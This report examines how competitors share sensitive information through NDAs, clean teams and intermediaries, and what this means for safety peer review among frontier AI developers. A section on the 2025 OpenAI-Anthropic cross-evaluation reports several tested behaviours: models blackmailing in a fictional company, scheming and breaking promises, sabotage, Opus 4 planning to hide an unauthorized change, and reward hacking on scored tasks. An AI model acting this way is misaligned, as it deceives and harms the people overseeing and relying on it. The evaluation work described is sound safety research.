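# How rival firms share sensitive information through clean teams and confidential intermediaries, and what frontier AI developers could use

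## What peer review would require rivals to reveal, and what stops them

Competing firms sometimes have good reason to compare confidential information. Airlines compare flight records to find hazards that appear too rarely in a single fleet to be noticed, banks share the technical traces of a break-in, and two manufacturers about to merge have to plan joint production while they are still rivals. But the same information could help a competitor win customers or help a group of competitors keep prices high. Industries have therefore developed arrangements that limit who sees the raw information and what the other firms receive. These arrangements rely on contracts, trusted third parties or, in a few cases, cryptography.

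A similar need has arisen among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Outsiders have few ways to check whether a company follows its framework. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and found that almost none obtains an independent review of its safety evaluations.

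Peer review could fill part of that gap. Qualified people from a developer's competitors, or acting for them, would examine its safety evidence and practices. This would be more like nuclear operators inspecting each other's plants than like refereeing journal articles, because the reviewers would look at how the company works as well as what it has written. Engineers at a competitor are well placed to judge such evidence, but their expertise would also help them use it for their own company.

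Developers have their own reason to want better information about each other, because several frameworks tie a company's duties to what its rivals do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They found that Google DeepMind may weigh "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" when it decides on a release, and that Meta's threshold applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A company that relies on such a clause has to know what rival models can do and how well their safeguards work, but it can learn rather little of this from public documents. Better information could also do harm, because peer review would make it easier to see when one company has a lower standard, and Stelling and colleagues report a worry among researchers that such a standard becomes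 the baseline for the rest.

### Three levels of material

How much a reviewer has to see depends on what the review is meant to settle. Warnings about attacks and incidents are the least sensitive material. If one developer warns the others that criminals are pasting a certain text into conversations to make its model ignore its safety training, they can test their own models the same afternoon. The warning reveals a weakness that the sender has presumably begun to fix, but very little about how it builds models. Developers already publish a good deal of this material. The Future of Life Institute lists nine OpenAI reports on malicious use between February 2024 and February 2026.

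Embarrassment and liability probably discourage companies from sharing warnings more than competition does. The law already requires some reporting, but to public authorities. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days under California's SB 53 and within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Both laws define the term narrowly. A breach of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts if this materially raises catastrophic risk. Many near misses fall outside these definitions, even though competitors could learn a lot from them.

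The methods and results of dangerous-capability tests carry more commercial risk. A report on an unreleased model would give the share of simulated network intrusions it completed, along with the tools, number of attempts and computing power it used. A rival would learn how strong the next product is and, from the state of the tests, roughly when it will go on sale. Testers try to draw out the most that a model can do, for instance by wrapping it in software that lets it plan and use tools (a scaffold), or by testing a variant that hasn't been trained to refuse. The Future of Life Institute describes both practices at the leading developers. These methods may be worth more to a rival than the score, because a scaffold that makes a model better at breaking into a test network may well make it better at ordinary programming, and the rival could copy it.

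The most sensitive information is the internal evidence that a developer follows its own framework: training details, monitoring logs and staff accounts. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training when its monitors detect a certain kind of deception. To check whether it did, a reviewer needs the log of the training run, including the alerts, their times and the decisions that followed. To tell a real alert from a false one, the reviewer also needs to know what data the model was learning from at that point and what behavior the training rewarded, which is close to the recipe for training the model.

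The computing overhead of safety work can also be commercially sensitive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a competitor with such a figure for every product could start to estimate margins. Staff accounts could expose the people who gave them, because readers can often guess who spoke when a team is small.

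But warnings and test scores cannot establish whether a company kept its word. Internal records show who approved what, and whether they did so before or after a particular test. One such detail is public because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model. Most proposals for cooperation do not cover access to such records. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven ways developers could cooperate, including incident sharing, joint testing and a coordinated pause, but none involves one company inspecting another's internal records.

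### What developers promise to share

Companies' written promises to share information are mostly promises to warn others. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on their commitments to share information with peers and government. Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% because they specify what they will share and with whom. G42 promises to share threat intelligence with industry partners. Anthropic promises to tell government safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, about worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon got 75%. Seven of the twelve got 25% or less, typically because they say only that they "may" or "aim to" share information with outside bodies.

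These scores measure the text of the companies' policies, which keeps changing. Anthropic's score seems to be based on an older version of its policy than the one it released in February 2026. xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in August 2025 it wrote that it "may notify" them. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its entire framework.

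Companies' actions can also differ from their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence, up to December 2024, that 16 companies had kept a set of commitments from 2023. It credited nine with sharing information with other companies, seven with belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and two with giving non-public information to government. OpenAI earned every point available for information sharing. Stelling and colleagues nonetheless gave its framework 10% on sharing with peers and government, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no written rule requires it to notify any outside body of an incident. These findings are compatible because OpenAI was sharing information without having bound itself to do so, and it could stop without breaking a promise.

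The most recent grades come from the July 2026 index, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) provides the December 2025 grades for comparison. Most of the ten indicators behind the information-sharing grade concern public disclosure and policy, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model. Only the indicator on incident reporting covers sharing with competitors, as one of several elements.

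| Developer | Written commitment to share with peers and government (Stelling and colleagues) | Information-sharing grade, December 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | Information-sharing grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | A- | B+ |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | C | B- |
| OpenAI | 10% | B | B- |

The closest thing to a promise about internal evidence is the outside compliance review. G42 committed to one every year and Anthropic to one roughly every year, but Anthropic limited the reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, another criterion that matters for any kind of review.

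### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and the EU directive of the same year both build on these elements. No office registers trade secrets, so an owner usually has to prove it took reasonable steps only when a dispute reaches court. Judges then consider measures such as passwords, limits on who could open the material, and confidentiality terms with employees and visitors. They do not require perfect security, but an owner who tells the secret to people under no duty to keep it loses the right, as the US Supreme Court stated in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A developer that opened its records to competitors without a confidentiality contract would give up its legal claim as well as the information.

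Even a good contract doesn't protect all material equally well. Files are relatively easy to protect because copying them usually leaves a record, a court can order their return, and a rival would not produce the same files independently. When Waymo, the self-driving car company under Google's parent, sued Uber in 2017, it could point to some 14,000 files that an engineer had allegedly downloaded before he left.

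A reviewer could learn some secrets without copying anything. In 2022, DeepMind published a finding that, for a given amount of computing power, developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. Had DeepMind kept this secret, a visiting reviewer could have learned it in conversation, and the reviewer's employer might then have changed its next training run. In court, the employer could have claimed that its own researchers had the idea independently. Independent discovery is legal, and the claim might even have been true. A court also could not have made the reviewer forget the finding. Knowledge of failure is just as hard to guard, since a reviewer who hears that a method didn't work after six months of trying can save their employer those six months.

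Even an honest company risks a lawsuit if its engineers look at a competitor's methods and it later launches something similar, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody look.

### Antitrust law on exchanging information

An owner who is willing to share may still run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and Felstead sets out the two main standards by which courts judge agreements between competitors. Courts condemn price fixing, limits on output and the division of markets whatever the justification (the *per se* rule). They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The rule of reason normally applies to an exchange of information with no agreement about prices or output behind it.

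In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to stick to any price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation, because a few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were interchangeable and the exchanges tended to steady prices. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering. The Court explained that such exchanges are not automatically illegal and can even make a market more competitive, depending on the industry's structure and the nature of the information. It also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent.

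In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee alleged that fourteen oil companies had held wages down by comparing detailed salary data, partly through a consultant. The federal appeals court in New York let the suit go ahead without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. It explained that sharing data causes more concern when the data are current rather than old, specific rather than aggregated, and private rather than public.

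A warning about an attack is fairly harmless by those criteria. Test results for an unreleased model are current, specific and private, and they could offer clues to launch plans. Training logs would also reveal costs and capacity. Lawyers call such material competitively sensitive information, meaning facts about prices, costs, output, customers or plans that could help rivals coordinate or reduce competition. Frontier AI also has few sellers, as the box market did, though its products differ much more than boxes do. Filtering can remove much of the danger, and US agencies once published numerical thresholds for anonymized data.

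The antitrust risk also depends on what developers do with the findings. Felstead considers a proposal in which all developers hire the same auditor and promise to pause certain work if any of them fails a test. One company's failure would then restrict the others' output, which brings the scheme close to conduct that courts condemn outright. He thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers at least an arguable case for the rule of reason. A review that ends in advice to the reviewed company looks much safer than one that ends in a joint delay. Reassurance from either federal agency offers limited protection because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Developers disagree over whether they need a statutory exemption, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

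European law is stricter in some respects. Under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, an exchange of intended prices or output plans can be unlawful "by object", meaning that nobody has to prove it affected the market. The Court of Justice presumes that a company which stays in the market uses what it has heard, and in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) it held that a single meeting can be enough. Even listening silently while a rival describes its plans is therefore risky. Companies can defend an agreement, but they must prove that its benefits outweigh the harm.

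### Arrow's disclosure problem

Even if good contracts and careful lawyers had dealt with all of this, two developers would still find it hard to strike a bargain, for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it and need not pay. A machine doesn't pose this problem, because the buyer can inspect it and hand it back.

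Developers would usually trade information for other information. Suppose one has a method for catching models that hide their abilities during tests, and another claims to have something comparable. Neither can tell whether the trade is fair without first seeing the other's method, so each has reason to offer its second-best material or to wait. A review raises the same problem, because the reviewer cannot tell which logs matter before reading them, and the company cannot tell whether the advice will be worth the exposure until it has shared them.

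This creates demand for an intermediary that competes with neither side. After seeing both sides' material, it can tell one developer that the other's method is worth having, or tell everyone that a company's logs match its public claims, without revealing the method or the logs. But the intermediary then holds the secrets of several competitors, it needs people skilled enough to judge them, and somebody has to pay it.

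Industries have tried several answers, some with an intermediary and some without:

- A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that limits how a recipient may use and pass on confidential information.
- A clean team is a small named group, walled off from competitive decisions, that sees a rival's sensitive data and reports only filtered conclusions; merging companies use them.
- Anonymized benchmarking lets a firm compare itself with its competitors on figures that carry no names.
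- A neutral aggregator collects confidential data from competitors and returns only combined or anonymized results, as happens with airline flight data.
- Peer inspection sends experienced staff from some operators into another operator's plant, as in nuclear power.
- An information-sharing center (ISAC) is a sector body through which members exchange warnings about threats and vulnerabilities.
- Joint computation uses cryptography or protected hardware to produce a shared result while each party's input stays hidden from the others.
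- An embedded assessor belongs to an independent organization and has continuing access inside a developer to examine its safety work.

Five questions make such different arrangements comparable: what information goes in, who sees it raw, what comes out and to whom, what deters misuse, and how anyone knows that the input is true and complete. The risk to trade secrets depends largely on what goes in and who sees it raw, while much of the antitrust exposure depends on what reaches competitors. Deterrence matters most for insights that can be stated in a sentence, because someone who takes one back to their employer is unlikely to be caught. A firm that sends wrong sales figures to a benchmark mostly distorts an average, but a developer under review may have much more to gain from leaving something out, possibly the very log that the reviewers need.

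## Nondisclosure agreements and the OpenAI-Anthropic cross-evaluation of 2025

A nondisclosure agreement is the simplest of these arrangements because it involves no intermediary. One company's employees see the other's raw information and promise to limit how they use it. This works tolerably well with a supplier or a bank, which has little use for the information in its own business, but it is riskier with a competitor, which could use nearly all of it.

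### The clauses of an NDA

Suppose one frontier AI developer lets three engineers from another read its monitoring logs to check whether it responds to alerts as it promised in its safety framework. The two developers' contract would have to define what counts as confidential. A broad definition covers anything the engineers see or hear, while a narrow one covers only material the owner has marked confidential. Nearly all definitions exclude information that is already public or that the recipient already knew, lawfully learns from someone else or develops independently.

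Owners can also lose protection through carelessness. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the contract protected information disclosed in meetings only if the owner confirmed in writing within twenty days that it was confidential. Convolve, which had developed technology for disk drives, hadn't sent written confirmation, and a US appeals court held that it had lost its trade secret claim to that information. Engineers who talk through a training log in a meeting could easily make the same mistake.

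The contract also states a permitted purpose, here the safety review, and forbids any other use. Courts enforce this restriction. Martin Marietta and Vulcan, two American producers of crushed stone, exchanged confidential data in 2010 while discussing a friendly merger. The talks lapsed, and Martin Marietta used the data to prepare a hostile bid. In 2012 a Delaware court found that Martin Marietta had broken their agreement and blocked the bid for four months. A takeover bid is public, but nobody outside a company will notice if one of its engineers uses what they saw in a rival's log to fix a fault in the company's own training run.

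Most NDAs limit access to people who need the information for the permitted purpose, sometimes listing them by name, and make their employer responsible if they breach the agreement. Choosing these people is awkward in a safety review, because lawyers or policy staff would be less of a commercial threat than engineers but also less able to judge the logs.

Some contracts contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its people remember without notes or files. It usually covers ideas and know-how but excludes patents, copyrights and anything memorized on purpose. Large technology companies ask for the clause because they cannot track what every engineer has heard. A developer under review that agreed to the clause would give away the most valuable things a visitor could learn. An engineer could not reconstruct a log from memory but could easily remember which kind of reward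 had made a model start to deceive its trainers, and the clause would allow them to use that at their own company. Without the clause, the same use would be a breach, though the owner would struggle to prove it.

NDAs between companies often last two to five years. The owner of a trade secret can lose its rights if the NDA has an end date, because US courts have sometimes taken this as a sign that the owner did not make reasonable efforts to keep the secret. Careful lawyers therefore extend the duty of confidentiality for as long as the information remains a trade secret. When the agreement ends, or whenever the owner asks, the recipient must return or destroy the material and often certify that it has done so. Backup copies are usually exempt, and an engineer's own notes are easy to overlook.

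If the recipient breaks the contract, the owner can ask a court for damages and for an injunction, which is an order to stop. Many NDAs state that any breach would cause irreparable harm, because courts rarely grant an injunction without it. For trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows compensation for the recipient's gains, and if the misuse was willful and malicious, a court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

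These clauses protect only the owner of the information. NDAs commonly disclaim any promise that the information is accurate or complete, so a reviewer who later discovers that a log was missing would have no claim under the contract.

### Why an NDA is a weak barrier between rivals

All of these remedies depend on the owner noticing the breach. After a review, the owner would see only that the rival's next model was better than its last, which is usually true of new models. To find out why, the owner would need the rival's training records, which a court will normally order the rival to hand over only once a lawsuit is under way.

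One of the three engineers might also leave for a third developer, which has not signed the agreement. The engineer may still owe a duty of secrecy, but the secret's owner can do little to stop them from taking the job. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let a court block someone from taking a job either. A court can put conditions on the job only if it has evidence of threatened misuse beyond the fact that the person knows a secret.

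Even when a claim succeeds, the remedy comes late. Waymo's suit against Uber over the downloaded files settled after a year, with Uber giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. That was quick for a case of this kind, and Waymo had unusually good evidence. A court would find it much harder to value one remembered insight about training, and by the time it ruled, several other developers might have the insight too.

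An NDA is still worth signing, if only to keep the owner's legal claim alive and to discourage people from copying files.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025 under trade secret law. To win such a case, a claimant needs to know a lot about its rival's conduct. It has to identify a trade secret and show that the defendant acquired it improperly, disclosed it or used it without consent, and that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the secret had come to it wrongfully.

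xAI claimed that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed this version in February 2026. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her as finding that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft, or that the employees used any stolen secret in their new jobs.

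The amended complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed he had revealed training techniques behind Grok 4. OpenAI says Li never worked for it and that it never obtained any xAI trade secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot refile the claim. She thought another attempt would be "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

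Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains the two gaps that Lin found in xAI's allegations. The first was whether OpenAI knew the information was secret. xAI alleged that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have thought the word referred to the secrecy of the recruitment process. Second, even if Li did reveal secrets, xAI had alleged only that OpenAI received them, and Lin held that a company must do something active to "acquire" a secret. She regarded questions about a candidate's past work as a routine part of hiring.

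An NDA would have closed the first gap, because a reviewer who signs one can hardly deny knowing that the material is confidential. But a reviewer receives the material with the owner's permission, so the owner would have to show what happened to it afterward. xAI could not show that for eight people who had moved to its competitor. A developer would face much the same difficulty after visiting reviewers had returned to their own offices.

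Apple's complaint against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, is more concrete. According to Mondaq, Apple alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop, exploited a login flaw to reach shared folders after he had left, and downloaded confidential material. These are only allegations, and OpenAI has said that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". But if the allegations are true, the downloads will have left records that Apple can present in court, unlike a talk in a recruiting meeting.

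The latest reported filings in the xAI case date from July 13, 2026. Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* reported that xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and that OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs. xAI had released Grok 4 a year earlier. By December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* was reporting test results for Grok 4.7, so even a successful appeal would concern techniques from a much older model.

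### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a way that mostly avoided these problems. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July, before GPT-5 came out. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

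Both companies worked through the public API, which outside programmers use to send text to a model and get its replies. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have interrupted the tests, but neither specified which ones. The results therefore apply to models with part of their protection removed and may not hold for products such as ChatGPT, which can have further filters and instructions.

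OpenAI tested whether the Claude models obeyed their standing instructions, resisted manipulation, invented facts and deceived people. In one test, a model had to keep a password secret while a user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. In another, the researchers disguised each of 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or turning it into a question about the past. The Claude models scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini, but the researchers read the failures themselves and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

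The models differed more clearly on factual questions that they had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of questions about music but only 33% of those about history. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and got more right but also more wrong. o3 had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers as the two Claude models.

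The tests for deception used 13 simulated work situations, which OpenAI had designed with Apollo Research, an independent testing organization. In one, the model could get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. The researchers ran each situation 100 times and counted how often the model broke a promise, lied or otherwise schemed. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, and the two companies' models had almost the same rates overall. OpenAI warned against close comparisons because it had built nearly all of these situations to expose weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models. Some models also recognized that they were being tested, which may have changed their behavior.

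Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that simulates a user and generates situations for the model under test. For its measures of misuse, Anthropic pooled about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250 longer ones, and another copy of Claude scored them, normally without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with dangerous requests, including plans for terrorist attacks, when their standing instructions encouraged them to cooperate. In most of these cases, a direct request was enough. o3 resisted such requests much better and matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most of the tests. It was also the most likely to refuse harmless requests, though it did so in only about 4% of conversations.

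Anthropic also placed the models in a fictional company where blackmail would serve their goals. o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the others. The researchers treat the figures as evidence that the behavior can occur, not as a measure of how often it would.

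Each company's unfamiliarity with the other's models also affected the results. Anthropic mostly used software it had built for Claude, which suited OpenAI's models less well. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using tools in about 6% of conversations, and Bowman and colleagues think their own software was almost certainly the cause. In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at carrying out a harmful side task unnoticed, but the researchers again attributed most of the gap to the software. Neither company was trying to rank the models precisely.

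Trade secrets may have limited even this exercise. Bowman and colleagues could not run any test that needed the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding this text from users. OpenAI, however, could quote Opus 4's reasoning, including a passage in which the model planned how to avoid admitting an unauthorized change. Such text is some of the best evidence that a model is deceiving someone on purpose.

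### The terms of the exercise and the dispute over Claude

Neither company's report mentions an NDA or any other contract for the exercise. They may have signed one, but nothing public shows what it covered, how long it lasted or whether it had a residuals clause. According to the reports, the companies agreed to test public models, relaxed certain filters, and exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. It is not clear whether either company could have insisted on changes.

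The best-known contract terms from this period are Anthropic's standard customer terms, because the company accused OpenAI of breaking them. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that Anthropic announced on August 1 that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. The announcement came after the tests but before the results were published. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's terms prohibit reverse engineering and using its models to develop competing products.

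OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was "industry standard" and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes her statement and Anthropic's promise to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and safety topics such as self-harm.

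This was in effect a dispute over permitted purpose. A developer that measures how a rival's model handles dangerous requests can use the result to check the rival's safety, improve its own product, or both, and its queries may look the same in each case. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the cutoff as unrelated to the joint tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Both statements are compatible with Anthropic's decision, but they show how much a joint exercise depends on the commercial relationship between the companies.

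### Plans for a second exercise

The companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September. Wallstreetcn's summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, dated the lawyers' discussions to earlier in the year. The proposed contract would have been legally binding. It would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and each would have promised not to keep the other's data.

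Accounts of the deal's outcome differ. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's account somewhat better. No signed agreement or second joint exercise appears to have become public by December 2026.

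The promise to delete data would have addressed a risk to both companies. A tester learns how the rival's model behaves, but its test questions pass through the rival's servers. A developer that kept those questions could train its next model to do well on them, which would make the test much less informative.

### What tests of a finished model leave out

The 2025 exercise put little of either company's confidential information at risk. Any programmer could buy access to the same models, although without the relaxed filters. Nobody needed to see training data, source code or internal messages, and the exercise included no unreleased models whose abilities could reveal launch plans. An engineer who later changed employers would have taken some knowledge of how to test models, but the companies were publishing much of that anyway. The exercise therefore provides almost no evidence about whether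 an NDA between developers would hold when the material was valuable.

This kind of test may not require a competitor. In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan compared how often models from several developers cheated on an assigned task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News reports that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much organizing, and thought that publishing the tests for anyone to use could scale better. Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool for automated audits described on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

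Such tests can still expose a false public claim. For example, a developer might state that its model refuses to help with explosives, and a rival might then get a recipe from it with one direct question. But the rival could not tell from the model's answers whether the developer missed the problem or found it before release and released the model anyway. It also could not tell whether anyone ignored an alert during training or used the model inside the company before testing was complete.

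A reviewer needs the internal records that both companies kept out of the exercise to answer those questions. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to open some of its own, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models. It gave this access to independent assessors, not to a competitor, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

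## Clean teams in mergers between competitors

Competitors that plan to merge share internal records with each other, often months before the deal closes. They rarely rely on an NDA alone to protect this information. They give the most sensitive files to a clean team, a group kept separate from the people who make competitive decisions.

### Why merging companies need each other's secrets

Public accounts give a buyer only part of the information it needs to value its target. Naughton (2006), in *Gun-Jumping and Premerger Information Exchange*, notes that a proper valuation may require the target's strategic plans, detailed costs and main customer contracts. A large contract, for instance, is worth much less if the customer can cancel it when the company changes owner. After signing an agreement, the two companies also plan how to combine their staff, computer systems and factories.

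If the deal collapses, a buyer that has seen a competitor's prices will still know them. Naughton advises sellers to ask whether they would regret sharing the information in that case. He adds that a worried seller can become "a champion of the antitrust laws" and exaggerate the legal risk to avoid sharing information.

US law treats merging companies as rivals until the deal closes. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait while the agencies decide whether to challenge it. Taking control of the seller during the wait is called "gun jumping". The government accused the software company Computer Associates of gun jumping because its merger agreement required the seller to get the buyer's approval for discounts above 20%. The government doesn't have to show that gun jumping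 harmed competition, and the maximum penalty was $51,744 a day in January 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Record $5.6M Penalty For HSR Act Violations in Verdun Oil Acquisition* (2025).

Section 1 of the Sherman Act also applies until closing, even to deals too small for the HSR Act, but a claim under it requires harm to competition. Naughton explains that exchanging information usually raises a problem under Section 1 rather than the HSR Act, because it does not by itself give the buyer control. The exchange can still help the government prove gun jumping if the buyer has also begun to run the seller's business.

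The rules become stricter after signing, although many executives expect them to loosen. The buyer has already agreed on a price, so it has less need for the seller's figures. Integration planning also involves more people than valuation does, and more of them work in the day-to-day business.

### The protocol step by step

The FTC published guidance on these exchanges in 2018. The law firm WilmerHale thought it largely restated what experienced lawyers were already telling clients. The guidance offers suggestions and doesn't promise immunity to companies that follow them. No later US guidance appears to have replaced it, but a 2025 settlement, described below, required one group of companies to use clean-team agreements.

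The seller first decides what the buyer needs at each stage. When there are a dozen bidders, general figures are usually enough, and the remaining bidders get more detail later. Most material can go to the ordinary deal staff, but current and future prices, detailed costs and strategic plans go only to the clean team.

Outside lawyers then vet each proposed member, including anyone who joins later. The FTC would exclude all staff responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning. Some employees remain eligible, such as a finance analyst with no say in prices. Jones Day's *FTC Warns Parties on Information Exchanges During M&A Due Diligence* also suggests outside consultants, who offer more protection but can be expensive, and retired or former employees with no continuing role in the business. Members sign an agreement that lets them discuss the material with each other and with the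 team's consultants, but not with colleagues outside the team.

The team reads the files in a data room, now usually a website that gives each person access only to particular documents. The FTC recommends that companies stop users from downloading or emailing confidential files. The seller replaces customers' names with codes and combines figures where it can. Lawyers also have to check whether someone could work out the hidden information from several documents. For example, if "Customer 7" buys 40% of the seller's output in Ohio, a competitor may know who it is.

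Suppose the buyer's board wants to know how much the merged company would save on steel. The clean team compares what each company pays each supplier and reports that the saving would be 4% to 6% of total steel costs. The FTC expects any report for business staff to contain only masked and combined information, and expects a lawyer to review it before it leaves the team. The board gets its estimate without the purchasing manager learning that the competitor pays one supplier less.

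Lawyers also have to check that people keep to the protocol. If they find a breach, the FTC wants the companies to stop the exchange at once and establish who used the information and how. It also advises them to report the breach before its staff find it. The risk of discovery is serious, because an agency investigating a merger can demand the companies' internal documents and emails.

If the deal closes, the companies no longer need the barrier. If it fails, the buyer must destroy the files, and the FTC recommends that it also destroy any analysis based on them. Team members still remember what they read, so many clean-team agreements keep them out of pricing, sales and strategy jobs for the competing products. These restrictions often last six months to a year, though the FTC's guidance sets no such period.

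### Insilco, XCL and Altice

Insilco, an Ohio manufacturer, bought the aluminum-tube business of its German competitor Lingemann in July 1996. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Insilco Corporation* (1998), before the deal closed Insilco had asked for and received Lingemann's price quotes and future pricing strategy for individual customers. It also got descriptions of past negotiations with customers. The merger left Insilco as the only North American supplier of large tubes and gave it more than 90% of the market for small ones.

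The FTC challenged the exchange as well as the merger. By then Insilco owned the business, so the FTC argued that the information could have harmed competition if the deal had failed. Insilco settled without admitting a violation. The FTC ordered it to sell two tube mills and barred it from exchanging such information before closing in future deals. The ban ran for 20 years in the tube business and 10 years for any other competing product.

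The order made an exception for an "Independent Agent", either an outsider or a company lawyer, who had no responsibility for prices and could not influence them. The agent could see everything and pass on a version without the forbidden details. This arrangement was essentially a clean team, and it came twenty years before the FTC's guidance.

A data room offers little protection if the wrong people can enter it. In July 2021 the oil producer XCL and its sister company Verdun agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025) alleges that XCL had "almost-unfettered access" to EP's customer contracts, prices and daily production reports. XCL also stopped EP's new drilling for several weeks, and Verdun told EP to raise some of its prices. According to the law firm Davis Polk,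 Verdun's sales and operations staff allegedly used data room information to set prices and contract terms while the companies were still competing.

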